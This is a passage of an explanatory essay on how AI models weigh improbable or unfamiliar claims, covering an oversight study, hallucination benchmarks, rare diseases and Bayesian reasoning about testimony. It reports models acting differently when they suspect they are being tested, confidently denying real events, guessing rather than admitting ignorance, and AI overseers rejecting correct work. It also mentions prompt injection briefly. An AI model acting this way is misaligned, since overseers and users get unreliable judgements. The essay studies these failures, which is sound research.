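The researchers kept the recommendation and reviews the same and varied the explanation that came with them. Some recommendations had no explanation, some had a four-step summary, and some had a seven-step walkthrough of each requirement. The most elaborate version added an eighth step claiming to have double-checked one requirement, which was false when the recommendation was wrong. The researchers also varied whether each review was labelled with its restaurant's name. Five overseers made 4,551 usable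 judgements.

The overseers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail, but the elaborate accounts made three of the five overseers much more likely to reject correct recommendations.

| Overseer | Correct answers rejected, reviews unlabelled (no account → most elaborate) | Correct answers rejected, reviews labelled (no account → most elaborate) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
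| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 | 22% → 30% and 26% → 37% | Little change |

With unlabelled reviews, false rejections across all five overseers rose from 39% with no description of careful work to 60% with the most elaborate one. The overseers distinguished true claims from false ones about equally well in both cases (d′ of 2.4 and 2.7), but their criterion rose from +0.94 to +1.58, where a higher value means a greater tendency to reject. The description of careful work therefore produced indiscriminate skepticism.

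The overseers' stated reasons partly support the idea that they rejected what they could not verify. In about 60% of the false rejections with unlabelled reviews, the overseer complained of being unable to tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews eliminated that complaint, but in about half of the remaining false rejections, the overseer objected that no review positively confirmed some requirement. This objection repeats the mistake about missing records. Seven short excerpts cannot cover every quality of four restaurants, so a good restaurant will often lack a confirming review.

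A longer account could make this worse by giving the overseer more statements to check. If an overseer can confirm each step 95% of the time and rejects the answer when any step fails, it will accept 81% of correct answers with four steps but only 66% with eight. Chen and colleagues did not test this calculation, and their results fit it only roughly, because most of the increase came between the four-step and seven-step accounts and the eighth step added nothing. Chen and colleagues also did not vary the number of checkable statements separately from the account's length or tone.

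Qwen's confidence gave no useful sign of its errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it rejected correct answers and 94.9 when it accepted them. The study covers only restaurant recommendations, but if the pattern holds elsewhere, a researcher who documents a discovery thoroughly could face more disbelief than one who merely states it. An older model might react this way to a long, correct proof of a problem that was unsolved when the model was trained.

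### Possible causes

An outdated picture of the world and a failure to search explain why a model lacks the right information, but not why it answers "That didn't happen" instead of "I don't know". One possibility is that some models rarely admit ignorance about anything. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* cites a test in which models could decline to answer. When Gemini 3 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1. This is conjecture from one model's score, but if Gemini 3 treats news the same way, its disbelief is a form of overconfidence, and making it more cautious about its own knowledge would reduce both kinds of error.

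Defences against deception may also contribute. Perplexity's fraud flag is one example, though the only evidence for it is the company's own explanation. Developers also train models to resist hoaxes and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page for the model to follow. If the strange content in the training examples is almost always deceptive, a model could learn to treat strangeness itself as a warning sign. No experiment described here tests this.

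A model may also reject true claims because it suspects it is being tested. Developers train and evaluate models on many invented scenarios, where a future date or an unheard-of event really is fictional. A model that saw many tests like the first Mount Sinai study, where every case contained a fabrication, would have good reason to expect one in the next case, but it would be a mistake to carry that expectation into conversations with real users. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* considers it plausible that "evaluation paranoia" causes some of Gemini 3's confusions.

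Suspicion of being tested could explain Karpathy's exchange, but so could a missing date, an outdated system prompt or training against hoaxes. Researchers could test the role of suspicion by giving a model the same true and false news with and without signs of a test, while keeping the stated date and system prompt fixed. If suspicion were the cause, the model should reject more of the true news when it sees signs of a test.

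## Can a model tell a rare disease from an invented one?

A chatbot can make both errors when users ask about rare diseases. It may reject a real disease that only a handful of papers describe, or accept an invented one, because it has read little or nothing about either.

Lucano, Lagorce and colleagues, in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases*, counted 6,527 rare diseases in the July 2025 edition of Orphanet, a catalogue maintained by a team at the French medical research institute Inserm. About 85% of rare diseases each affect fewer than one person in a million, but all rare diseases together affect an estimated 329 to 624 million people, roughly 4–8% of the world's population. Many families spend five to seven years looking for the right diagnosis, according to *More Than 30 Million Americans Living with Rare Diseases* (2026), a press release from the American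 patient organisation NORD.

Other counts are higher. Citeline's *6,000, 7,000, 10,000?* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration puts the number at more than 7,000 and the National Institutes of Health puts it at 10,000. Part of the difference may come from what counts as a separate disease, since Orphanet's total leaves out 1,084 subtypes.

The catalogue also changes. Between 2020 and 2025, Orphanet added an average of 123 diseases a year and retired 44, some because they turned out to be part of another disease. To enter the catalogue, a disease needs a well-defined set of symptoms and at least two unrelated patients in the medical literature, or two from one family if the genetic cause is clear. A real disease can therefore have only two known patients. The catalogue also lists 325 diseases that have had no new publications in 25 years.

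Even looking up a disease's name can mislead. Lucano and colleagues found an exact equivalent for only 6.4% of Orphanet's diseases in ICD-10, the most widely used system of diagnostic codes, compared with 94.8% in SNOMED CT, another medical vocabulary. An assistant that assumed a disease was invented because it was missing from ICD-10 would reject most rare diseases.

### Two real diseases that sound made up

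Alpha-gal syndrome is an allergy to red meat that people get from tick bites. It sounds like a hoax, partly because the reaction usually starts hours after the meal, while most food allergies start within minutes. Doctors found the explanation through a cancer drug, cetuximab, which caused severe allergic reactions in an unusually large share of patients in the south-eastern United States. In 2008, a team that included Thomas Platts-Mills, an allergist at the University of Virginia, reported that most of the patients who reacted had antibodies to a sugar in the drug before their first dose. The sugar, alpha-gal, is also in beef, pork and lamb. The researchers then found the same antibodies in people who had reacted to meat, and later showed that antibody levels rose after tick bites.

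Alpha-gal syndrome may not be rare. In 2023, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that up to 450,000 Americans might have it, more than twice the American limit for a rare disease. In a survey the agency published the same year, 42% of doctors and other clinicians had never heard of it.

VEXAS syndrome is a real disease with a name that sounds invented. The letters stand for vacuoles, E1 enzyme, X-linked, autoinflammatory and somatic. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health described it in 2020 after searching the DNA of about 2,500 people with unexplained illnesses, many of whom had recurrent fevers and inflammation. Three men had mutations at the same point in a gene called UBA1. The team then looked for more cases and found 25 in all, all men, with fevers, inflamed cartilage and abnormal blood cells. Doctors had previously given them various other diagnoses.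 A later study of patients in Pennsylvania suggested that about 1 in 4,000 men over 50 has the mutation.

People had VEXAS long before it was named in 2020, but the name could not have appeared in training data that ended in 2019. The name alone would not have helped distinguish it from an invented disease. Other laboratories confirmed that VEXAS was real by finding its mutation in their own patients. Bixonimania, which was invented, had no mutation or similar marker for laboratories to find.

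### Existing and having

"Does VEXAS exist?" and "Does this man have VEXAS?" are different questions, and an assistant can go wrong by letting its answer to one decide the other. It may wrongly suggest that a disease doesn't exist because it thinks the user is very unlikely to have it, or diagnose the disease too readily after looking it up and finding that it is real.

Suppose a disease certainly exists and affects one person in a million. A certain pattern of symptoms appears in 90% of people who have the disease and in one in 1,000 people who don't. In a country of 10 million people, 10 have the disease and 9 of them show the pattern, but so do about 10,000 people without it. Someone with the pattern therefore has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of having the disease. If a genetic test catches every case and wrongly flags one in 100,000 people without the disease, a positive result raises that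 person's chance to about 99%.

The calculation is for someone picked at random from the population, so it doesn't apply to a user who writes "my haematologist says I have VEXAS". The haematologist has probably seen a test result.

A patient is also much more likely to have some rare disease than any particular one. By the estimates above, 4–8% of people have a rare disease. An assistant could reasonably tell someone with years of unexplained symptoms to ask about rare diseases while doubting each specific diagnosis.

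Models have not been very good at naming the specific rare disease a patient has. *MIMIC-RD* (Eiz AlDin, Wu et al., 2026) tested this on real hospital records. A language model searched the notes of 1,000 patients for rare diseases and flagged 223 of them. Four medical students checked the results, and at least three had to agree before a patient was included in the test. That left 145 patients with 192 diagnoses between them.

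The researchers gave five models a list of each patient's symptoms and other findings, 128 on average, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, ranked the right disease first 20% of the time and in its top ten 40% of the time. A related model with extra biomedical training scored only 9% and 26%. When the models missed the right disease, the patient usually had at least one finding from its textbook description, but the models ranked other diseases higher. This mistake is easy to make because a single symptom can belong to more than 1,000 rare diseases.

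These are older open models, and current ones may do much better. The test was harder because a hospital patient's record contains many findings unrelated to the rare disease, but easier because the instructions asked only for rare diseases, so the models didn't have to suspect one in the first place.

*Evaluating Large Language Models on Rare Disease Diagnosis* (Gupta, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 176 cases from the television series *House M.D.* GPT-4o mini diagnosed 16% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro 39%. I would not read much into the exact figures, because each model wrote its own version of the cases from a fan site's episode summaries, and a program marked the answers by comparing words.

 

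Researchers have studied patients' own questions even less. *An Underexplored Frontier* (Zhan, Hou and colleagues, 2026) searched for studies of models that answer questions from people with rare diseases or educate them, and found 12. All of them used ChatGPT, and most relied on prepared questions.

### PhantomBench

A diagnosis test starts from symptoms and assumes the disease exists. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if something exists, using 62,411 names of things that do not. Of these, 36,901 are terms, mostly medical, and the rest are names of events, places and creative works. Jung and Gonen made 1,626 of the medical terms from a list of real disease names.

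Each invented term is a real term with half of its words replaced. The replacements are words from other real terms or blends of two words. For example, "enteric" and "macromolecule" were blended into "entermolecule", which replaced "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to make "entermolecule chemistry". The invented diseases include "hemophilia lymphoma" and "myelopathy carcinomas". Other invented names, such as those of events, combine a common pattern with a rarer word, as in "Battle for Wagner".

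They then searched for every name in Dolma, a public collection of text containing more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and kept only the names that never appeared. This filter is sensible, but it will let some real things through. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so a disease that doctors named in 2024 would pass as invented. An exact search also misses anything that usually goes by a slightly different name. One of the supposedly non-existent terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a deworming drug that dealers often mix into cocaine, and doctors have described the skin damage it can cause. Since dermatitis means inflamed skin, a model that explains this term isn't obviously making anything up.

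Two people rated a sample of the names for plausibility. The invented terms averaged 3.9 out of 5 and the rare real terms 3.5, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample was small and the raters hardly agreed, but nothing suggests that the invented terms sounded less real than the real ones.

Jung and Gonen asked six models several kinds of question about each name. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether they abstained, which could mean expressing doubt, asking for context or suggesting that the user meant something else. Any other answer counted as a failure. On average, the models failed 16.2% of the time when asked whether a thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. They failed more often on the invented diseases.

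| Model | Failed when asked whether the invented disease exists | Failed when asked what it means |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 38% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 42% | 69% |
| Average | 22% | 47% |

Jung and Gonen attribute the gap to the presupposition in "What does X mean?" That fits the Mount Sinai studies but can't fully explain the gap. Asking when someone first identified a disease also presupposes that it exists, yet the six models failed on only 21% of those questions, about the same as when asked directly. One reason may be that a date is harder to make up than a meaning, since a model can guess what "hemophilia lymphoma" means from its two words, but the name gives no clue to a year. Another may be that the scoring can count an answer as abstaining when it gives no date but still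 treats the disease as real.

Bigger models were not reliably better. Llama 3 70B failed on 51% of questions about the meaning of invented terms, compared with 26% for the 8B version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, failed on only 3% when asked whether a term existed but on 35% when asked what it meant. It could presumably have recognised most of the terms it missed as fake if the user had asked whether they existed.

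Jung and Gonen read 64 answers in which a model had abstained and found that 11 still contained false information about something related.

### What the correlations imply

The three models that abstained most on invented things, Llama 3.1 8B and the two Qwen models, also tended to abstain more on common real ones, so some of their success came from abstaining more often in general.

Jung and Gonen also compared invented names with rare real ones, which appeared at most 15 times in Dolma, and with common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. They tested 64 combinations of eight models, four kinds of question and two sets of names. Where models abstained more on invented names, they usually abstained more on rare real ones too (a correlation of 0.755, where 1 is a perfect match). The correlation with common names was much weaker, at 0.322.

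To know how well a model tells rare things from invented ones, we need the difference between its abstention rates on the two. A correlation leaves out that difference, so it doesn't show that the models can't tell them apart. The imaginary model that a tester warned about invented diseases rejected more diseases of both kinds, but it could still tell real from invented as well as before.

The correlations suggest that the models and questions differed largely in their thresholds for accepting a name. Rare diseases and invented ones are both near the borderline, so a stricter threshold affects both. A model will accept a disease as familiar as diabetes under almost any threshold, which would explain the weaker correlation for common things.

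If this is right, any harm from making an assistant more skeptical would fall mainly on people with rare diseases. A developer who tested for false rejections using common diseases such as diabetes and asthma would see almost none of it.

PhantomBench compares 1,060 invented terms with 1,000 rare real ones, which comes close to comparing invented diseases with equally obscure real ones. But 200 of the real terms come from the list of disease names, and none of the invented terms were made from that list, so the two groups differ in subject as well as in whether the terms are real. None of the studies described here pairs individual rare diseases with invented ones.

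The models are also old. The six main ones date from 2024 and 2025, and Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5. The six are also small enough to run on a good home computer. Jung and Gonen note that commercial chatbots now often search the web first, which helps them abstain when a search finds nothing. Searching would help less with a disease like bixonimania, for which a search did find something, or with a real disease that is hardly mentioned online.

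### How often current models guess

For newer models, the closest evidence comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions in fields such as health, law and software, and reports what it calls a hallucination rate. To calculate this rate, it divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to answer. The rate measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have admitted that it didn't know.

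The differences in autumn 2026 were very large. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra appeared alongside Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model and effort setting | Guessing rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% |

A low guessing rate doesn't mean that a model knows more. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test's results page, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which makes its guessing rate about 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Carbon may have given fewer right answers because it knows less, or because it held back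 some answers that would have been right.

A model can guess less often without becoming less accurate. The guessing rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reported no loss of accuracy. The newer model seems to be better at distinguishing questions it can answer from those it can't. Artificial Analysis changed its set of questions in October, so these two figures aren't directly comparable with the ones in the table.

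A model that guesses on half the questions it can't answer will probably also describe some invented diseases, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test this, because its questions have real answers. A low guessing rate also doesn't show that a model handles questions about rare diseases well. A model could get a rate of zero on questions about VEXAS by answering "I don't know" to all of them. That is better than telling a patient that the disease doesn't exist, but it doesn't help someone who has just been diagnosed with it.

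## How much evidence does an improbable claim need?

An assistant that doesn't recognise a disease or a news event can still ask how probable such a claim was before anyone reported it, and how good the report is. Bayes' rule combines the two. It is easiest to use with odds, where 1 to 1,000 means one true claim for every 1,000 false ones:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

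To turn odds back into a probability, divide them by one plus themselves.

Suppose the odds that a claim is true are 1 to 1,000, and someone reports that it is true. Suppose also that such a report is 50 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 50. The new odds are 1/1,000 × 50 = 0.05, and the probability that the claim is true is 0.05/1.05, or about 5%.

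Counting cases shows why the figure is so low even for a fairly good report. Suppose there are 100 true claims and 100,000 false ones, and each reporter confirms half of the true claims and 1% of the false ones. Each row of the table shows the claims that remain when confirmation from one more independent reporter is required.

| Reports in favour | True claims left | False claims left | Probability that the claim is true |
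|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1% |
| One | 50 | 1,000 | 5% |
| Two | 25 | 10 | 71% |
| Three | 12.5 | 0.1 | 99% |

An assistant that accepted the claim after one report would be wrong about 95% of the time. But that report has made the claim about 50 times as probable as before, which is a good reason to look for a second report.

### Copies and independent reports

The second report raises the probability to 71% only if it is independent of the first. Someone who copies the first report will write the same words whether the claim is true or false, so the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 5%.

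A second report is much weaker evidence if the reporter may have copied the first. Suppose the second reporter has an 80% chance of copying the first report and a 20% chance of investigating properly. The chance of a second confirmation is then 90% if the claim is true and 80.2% if it is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 50 to about 1.1, so the second report raises the probability of the claim only from 4.8% to 5.3%.

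The blog posts, preprints and journal citation about bixonimania all led back to one team, though they looked like several sources. The citation therefore added no evidence that the disease existed.

Independent reports can add up to strong evidence even when each witness is unreliable. The philosopher of science John Earman shows in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000) that each witness only has to be more likely to report the event if it happened than if it didn't. Suppose each witness would report an event 90% of the time if it happened and 60% of the time if it didn't. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and 35 such reports would make a one-in-a-million event more probable than not.

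Early attempts at this calculation went wrong. In an anonymous essay of 1699, which Earman reprints, ten witnesses who each deserve half of full belief together give 1,023/1,024 of certainty. The formula ignores how improbable the event was to begin with. It also fails badly if "half" means that each witness is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, because ten such witnesses provide no more evidence than a coin toss.

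Claims often have many witnesses, but those witnesses are much less often independent of one another. Many people who say that aliens abducted them draw similar pictures of their captors. Earman takes the similarity as evidence that they have seen the same television programmes.

### Hume and the Indian prince

In his essay "Of Miracles" (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked how much testimony it would take to establish a miracle. He argued that we believe witnesses because, in our experience, they usually tell the truth. But we have also found, without exception, that dead people stay dead. When someone reports a resurrection, Hume weighs our experience of witnesses against our experience of death. He will believe the report only if its falsehood "would be more miraculous, than the fact, which it endeavours to establish".

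In the second half of the essay, Hume argued that no recorded miracle had come close to meeting this standard. He said none had enough witnesses with good sense, education and a reputation to lose. He added that people enjoy being astonished and astonishing others, and that religious feeling makes both tendencies worse. Since rival religions contradict each other, he also thought testimony for one religion's miracles counted against the miracles of all the others.

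Hume's critics used ice as a counterexample. John Locke had already told of a king of Siam who refused to believe the Dutch ambassador's account of frozen water. Hume added an Indian prince to the 1750 edition of his essay and said that the prince "reasoned justly" in rejecting the first reports of frost, though very strong testimony should have persuaded him. But if Hume's uniform experience of people staying dead amounts to a proof against resurrection, then the prince's equally uniform experience of liquid water amounted to a proof against ice.

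Hume tried to avoid this problem in a footnote. He wrote that the people of Sumatra had never seen water in Moscow in winter, so they could not be sure what it would do there. This is sensible, but Earman points out that any new case differs from the old ones in some way, and that someone has to find out which differences matter. Nobody in Sumatra could have known in advance that temperature was one of them.

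Richard Price, the minister and mathematician who published Thomas Bayes' work after his death, replied to Hume in *Four Dissertations* (1767). He denied that experience could ever amount to proof. If a solid object with unknown markings lands on the same face a million times in a row, the probability that it will land on that face next time is 1,000,001/1,000,002 by the rule that he and Bayes used, which is very high but leaves room for an exception.

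Price also thought Hume was wrong to weigh the improbability of an event directly against the reliability of the witness. Suppose a newspaper is right two times in three and reports nine uncommon events, such as a birth of triplets or a death by lightning. Each event is rarer than a newspaper error, but a reader who rejected all nine reports for that reason would reject about six true ones.

Earman takes Price's first objection further. If uniform experience makes an exception impossible, no later evidence can count in its favour. Yet physicists have watched enormous numbers of protons without seeing one decay, and they still run experiments to look for it. If uniform experience only makes an exception very improbable, then Hume has no proof, and enough testimony could overcome that improbability. In that case, Earman argues, Hume's maxim just means that testimony makes a miracle credible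 when it makes the miracle more probable than not, which nobody disputes.

Vanderburgh (2005), in *Of Miracles and Evidential Probability*, tries to vindicate Hume. Millican (2013), in *Earman on Hume on Miracles*, calls Earman's attack "abusive and merciless" and thinks Hume's essay has flaws but is much better than Earman allows.

Much of Hume's argument survives even if Earman is right. It still makes sense to ask, before believing an astonishing report, how easily it could have arisen without the event. Hume's remarks about the love of wonder give reasons to expect false reports of marvels. But the step from "never observed" to "impossible" does not survive. ChatGPT took that step when it denied the capture of Maduro, an event as far outside its training data as winter was outside the prince's experience.

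### The lottery objection

Lotteries seem to be a counterexample to the rule that improbable claims need strong evidence. Suppose a newspaper that is right 99% of the time prints the winning number in a lottery with a million tickets. Readers believe the newspaper, and they are right to, even though an error seems far more likely than the event it reports. The chance of an error is one in 100, while the chance that this number would win was one in a million.

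The relevant probability is that of the newspaper printing this particular number by mistake, rather than making any error at all. If another number had won, the newspaper would have had to make a mistake and also print this number out of the 999,999 wrong ones. The chance of that is about one in 100 million.

Now suppose a man says his own ticket has won. A real winner would certainly say so, but suppose one losing ticket holder in 1,000 would also say so, as a lie or a joke. A million tickets then produce one true claim and about 1,000 false ones.

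| Report | Chance of this report if true | Chance of this report if false | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper prints the winning number | 99% | About 1 in 100 million | About 99 million | 99% |
| Man says his ticket won | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |

Both claims have a prior probability of one in a million. The man may even be more honest than the newspaper, since he misleads people only one time in 1,000. But the newspaper's errors are spread over all the wrong numbers, while a lying ticket holder will always name his own. The strength of each report as evidence therefore depends on how likely that particular report would be if it were false.

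Price understood that a witness's motives matter. He imagined a group of people betting that a certain number will be drawn first. They will hesitate to believe someone who knows about the bet and announces that number, but they will believe a stranger who has never heard of the bet. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later calculated how large this effect can be. In his example, a witness who lies one time in ten announces that number 79 was drawn from an urn holding 1,000 numbers. If the witness has no reason to prefer 79, the probability that he is right is 90%. If he has money on 79 and would name it in one lie out of nine, the probability drops to 7.5%.

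But Laplace's next example shows that Price was wrong to think that an honest witness who is right nine times in ten always makes an event 90% probable, however improbable it was before. An urn holds 999 black balls and one white one, and a witness with the same record says that someone has drawn the white ball. Whenever he gets a black ball wrong, he says "white", because that is the only wrong answer. In 1,000 draws, he will report the white ball correctly about 0.9 times and wrongly about 100 times, so the probability that he is right is only 0.9%. Earman reaches the same result for a witness who never lies but sometimes misjudges the colour.

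An assistant receives reports of both kinds. A user's report that a haematologist has diagnosed VEXAS is like the newspaper's, because a mistaken doctor could have given any of thousands of other diagnoses. A user who claims to have cured cancer is more like the ticket holder, because the people who are wrong about this all make the same claim.

Details can mislead in the same way. A precise detail is good evidence if an error would rarely produce it, but a fabricator can add as many as they like. The bixonimania preprint, for example, reported an impressive p-value that was made up.

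### When evidence mainly supports deception

The calculations so far consider only whether a claim is true or false. But a false claim can reach us in several ways, and strong evidence for the claim may mainly make one of these more probable. The American physicist E. T. Jaynes discussed this in *Queer uses for probability theory* (2012), a chapter of a posthumous textbook. His example was a published experiment that seemed to show that a Mrs Stewart was telepathic.

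Jaynes did not rule out extrasensory perception (ESP), but explanations such as mistakes in the records, tricks by Mrs Stewart, withheld data or outright fabrication all seemed more plausible to him. Ricochet's *ESP and the Other Guy’s Zombie Army* explains that Jaynes called all of these "deception", even honest mistakes.

In a simple example, someone tries to guess cards that each show one of five symbols. Before the test, an observer puts the probability of real telepathy at one in a billion and the probability of deception at one in 10,000. The observer assumes that either would make every guess correct, while luck would make one guess in five correct on average.

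| Correct guesses in a row | Luck | Deception or error | Telepathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.01% | 1 in 1 billion |
| 5 | 76% | 24% | 1 in 420,000 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 1 in 100,000 |

The first ten guesses all but rule out luck, and nearly all of the probability goes to deception. Telepathy becomes 10,000 times as probable as before, reaching one in 100,000. Another thousand correct guesses would not raise it further, because they are equally likely under telepathy and deception. This is why Jaynes wrote that "issuing reports of sensational data defeats its own purpose", in a passage quoted in *E. T. Jaynes Explains Why People Aren’t Convinced by Climate Change Evidence*.

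Hume made a similar point. He imagined historians agreeing that Queen Elizabeth died, spent a month in her grave and then returned to rule England for three more years. Her doctors, the court and Parliament all vouch for it. Hume would still conclude that she had faked her death, because "knavery and folly" are so common. Adding more courtiers doesn't help if they could all be part of one plot. But Hume would believe in eight days of darkness over the whole earth if writers in every language recorded it and travellers from every country told the same story, which no single plot could easily arrange.

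To raise the probability of telepathy any further, the observer needs evidence that deception would be unlikely to produce, such as the same results in a laboratory run by people who expect the test to fail. The search results that convinced Gemini 3 of the date were evidence of this kind, because Karpathy didn't control them.

Jaynes' argument also explains how two people can see the same evidence, reason correctly and end up further apart. Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that a new pesticide is safe. A television channel then reports that it is. Ann trusts the channel and thinks the report is three times as likely if the pesticide is safe as if it is dangerous. Ben thinks the channel runs such stories mainly when its advertisers have something to hide, so he considers the report three times as likely if the pesticide is dangerous. Ann is now at 75% and Ben at 25%. A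 second report that they both treat as independent evidence takes them to 90% and 10%.

Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. They disagree about how reliable the channel is, and more reports from it will move their beliefs further apart. They would do better to look for evidence about the channel's record, or for a source they both trust.

An assistant that is suspicious of its users is in Ben's position, and it usually cannot check their claims itself. Jaynes was in a similar position in *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers*, where he notes that he was not present at the experiment and can affirm only that someone reported it in a real publication.

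### "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence"

The astronomer Carl Sagan made the sentence "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" famous in *Broca's Brain* (1979), though the idea is much older. Laplace had written that more extraordinary events need stronger proofs, and in 1975 Marcello Truzzi had demanded "extraordinary proof" for extraordinary claims. Deming (2016) argues in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", and that people have since used the slogan to dismiss whatever departs from majority opinion. One of Deming's examples is the hypothesis that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago. Critics called it an extraordinary claim, although it had physical evidence behind it, such as iridium-rich layers of sediment.

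Deming takes his definition of an extraordinary claim from Hume. A claim is extraordinary only if a huge number of observations contradict exactly that claim, and extraordinary evidence is an even larger number of observations in its favour. If people have watched lead fall a million times, the claim that it can hang in the air needs a million and one observations in its favour. But the claim that someone could build a flying machine was never extraordinary, because observations of falling stones don't contradict a claim about machines with wings and engines.

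Deming rightly separates claims that conflict with what we know from claims that are merely new, a useful distinction for an assistant. Nothing a model learned before 2020 contradicted the existence of VEXAS, but a claim that VEXAS patients can live without oxygen would contradict basic physiology.

The rest of the definition works less well, because counting observations ignores how good they are. Laplace wrote that if we saw a hundred dice all land on the same face, we should examine the circumstances carefully, ask other witnesses and then accept that it happened. A few careful observations would be enough, however many ordinary throws people had seen before.

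Deming also requires the contrary observations to match the claim in every respect. He therefore thinks a first report of cold fusion, a way of getting energy from nuclear reactions at ordinary temperatures, leaves the evidence "one-to-zero" in its favour. By that standard almost nothing would be extraordinary, since no two experiments are identical. The standard also ignores indirect evidence, such as what physicists know about atomic nuclei and how often first reports of new effects turn out to be mistaken. Earman notes that the Indian prince had presumably seen molten metal harden as it cooled, and this indirect evidence was a reason to take the story of ice a little more seriously.

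Bayes' rule gives a more useful version of the slogan. To become more probable than not, a claim needs evidence with a likelihood ratio greater than the odds against it. If the odds are a million to one against, the evidence must be more than a million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false.

A few good, independent reports can make even a very improbable claim probable. If each report has a likelihood ratio of 50, a claim with a prior probability of one in 1,000 needs three reports to pass 95%, and a claim at one in a million needs five. Whether 95% is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

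### Why a prior should never be zero

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence, so someone who gives a claim zero probability can never learn that it is true. A prior probability of one in a billion would rise to 94% after six independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 50.

The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name "Cromwell's rule" to the advice to avoid probabilities of zero outside matters of pure logic, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". The rule also applies to certainty that a claim is true, since that means giving its opposite a probability of zero.

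A person can follow the rule and still be very skeptical. Earman doesn't believe that aliens abduct people, and he says hundreds of millions of witnesses in an opinion poll would not change his mind. But he refuses to set the probability at zero, partly because many stars have planets and life may have evolved on some of those planets. He says pieces of a flying saucer would sway him.

A developer can break Cromwell's rule by accident. Suppose a system prompt tells an assistant to treat any event after its training cutoff as fictional. If the assistant obeys, no search result can convince it that such an event happened, no matter how many newspapers report it.

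### Where the prior comes from

Choosing a prior is harder than applying the rule. The usual method is to find a class of similar claims and ask how many turned out to be true, but every claim belongs to many classes. Suppose a user asks about a disease the assistant has never heard of. Suppose, for illustration, that unfamiliar disease names are real half the time in doctors' letters, one time in 50 on anonymous health blogs, and one time in 1,000 in questions from people testing chatbots. A report with a likelihood ratio of 50 would then make the disease 98%, 51% or 5% likely to be real, respectively. The assistant often can't tell which kind of user it has, so it doesn't know which prior to use.

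A narrower class fits the case better. Earman agrees with Hume that religious enthusiasts in general have probably often imagined miracles. But the record might be much better for believers who think faith shouldn't rest on miracles and who want to keep false ones out of the canon. However, narrow classes contain few past cases, and sometimes none. In some areas, such as published research, repeat studies give at least a rough count of how many findings hold up.

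An assistant can also easily count the same fact twice. If it gives a disease a low prior because the disease appears only in an unreviewed preprint, it should not lower the probability again because nobody has reviewed the preprint.

The rules of probability don't settle which prior is right. The philosopher Richard Swinburne has argued that the available evidence strongly supports the existence of the Christian God. Earman considers the same evidence and gives God's existence a low probability. Earman accepts that both positions are consistent with Bayes' rule, since the rule only governs how each man should change his mind.

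An assistant's estimate can also be wrong because of possibilities nobody has thought of. As Deming remarks, it is fairly easy to assess what we know and difficult to "fathom the depths of our ignorance". To work out a likelihood ratio, an assistant has to estimate how probable the report would be if the claim were false, which means considering every way a false report could arise. Before bixonimania, few people would have thought of a researcher inventing a disease to test chatbots. Unknown possibilities can also make a strange claim true. In 2000, a doctor whose patient fell ill hours after eating steak might have considered food poisoning or coincidence, but would hardly have considered a tick bite.

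One precaution is to set aside some probability for explanations that are not on the list. Three independent reports raised the probability of a claim from about 1 in 1,000 to 99%. If there is a 1% chance that all three reporters relied on the same source without anyone noticing, the probability falls to 56%. Two reports with the same allowance also give 56%, so the third adds almost nothing. To become much more confident, the assistant would need evidence that could not have come from the same source, such as a laboratory finding the disease's mutation in its own patients.

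## What does the history of dismissed discoveries show?

People with an unlikely idea often point out that experts once rejected continental drift. Scientists have dismissed some claims that turned out to be true and taken up others that turned out to be false. Five of the dismissed claims and four of the false ones show how reasonable the doubt was at the time, and whether anyone could have told true claims from false ones before the answer was known.

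### Stones from the sky

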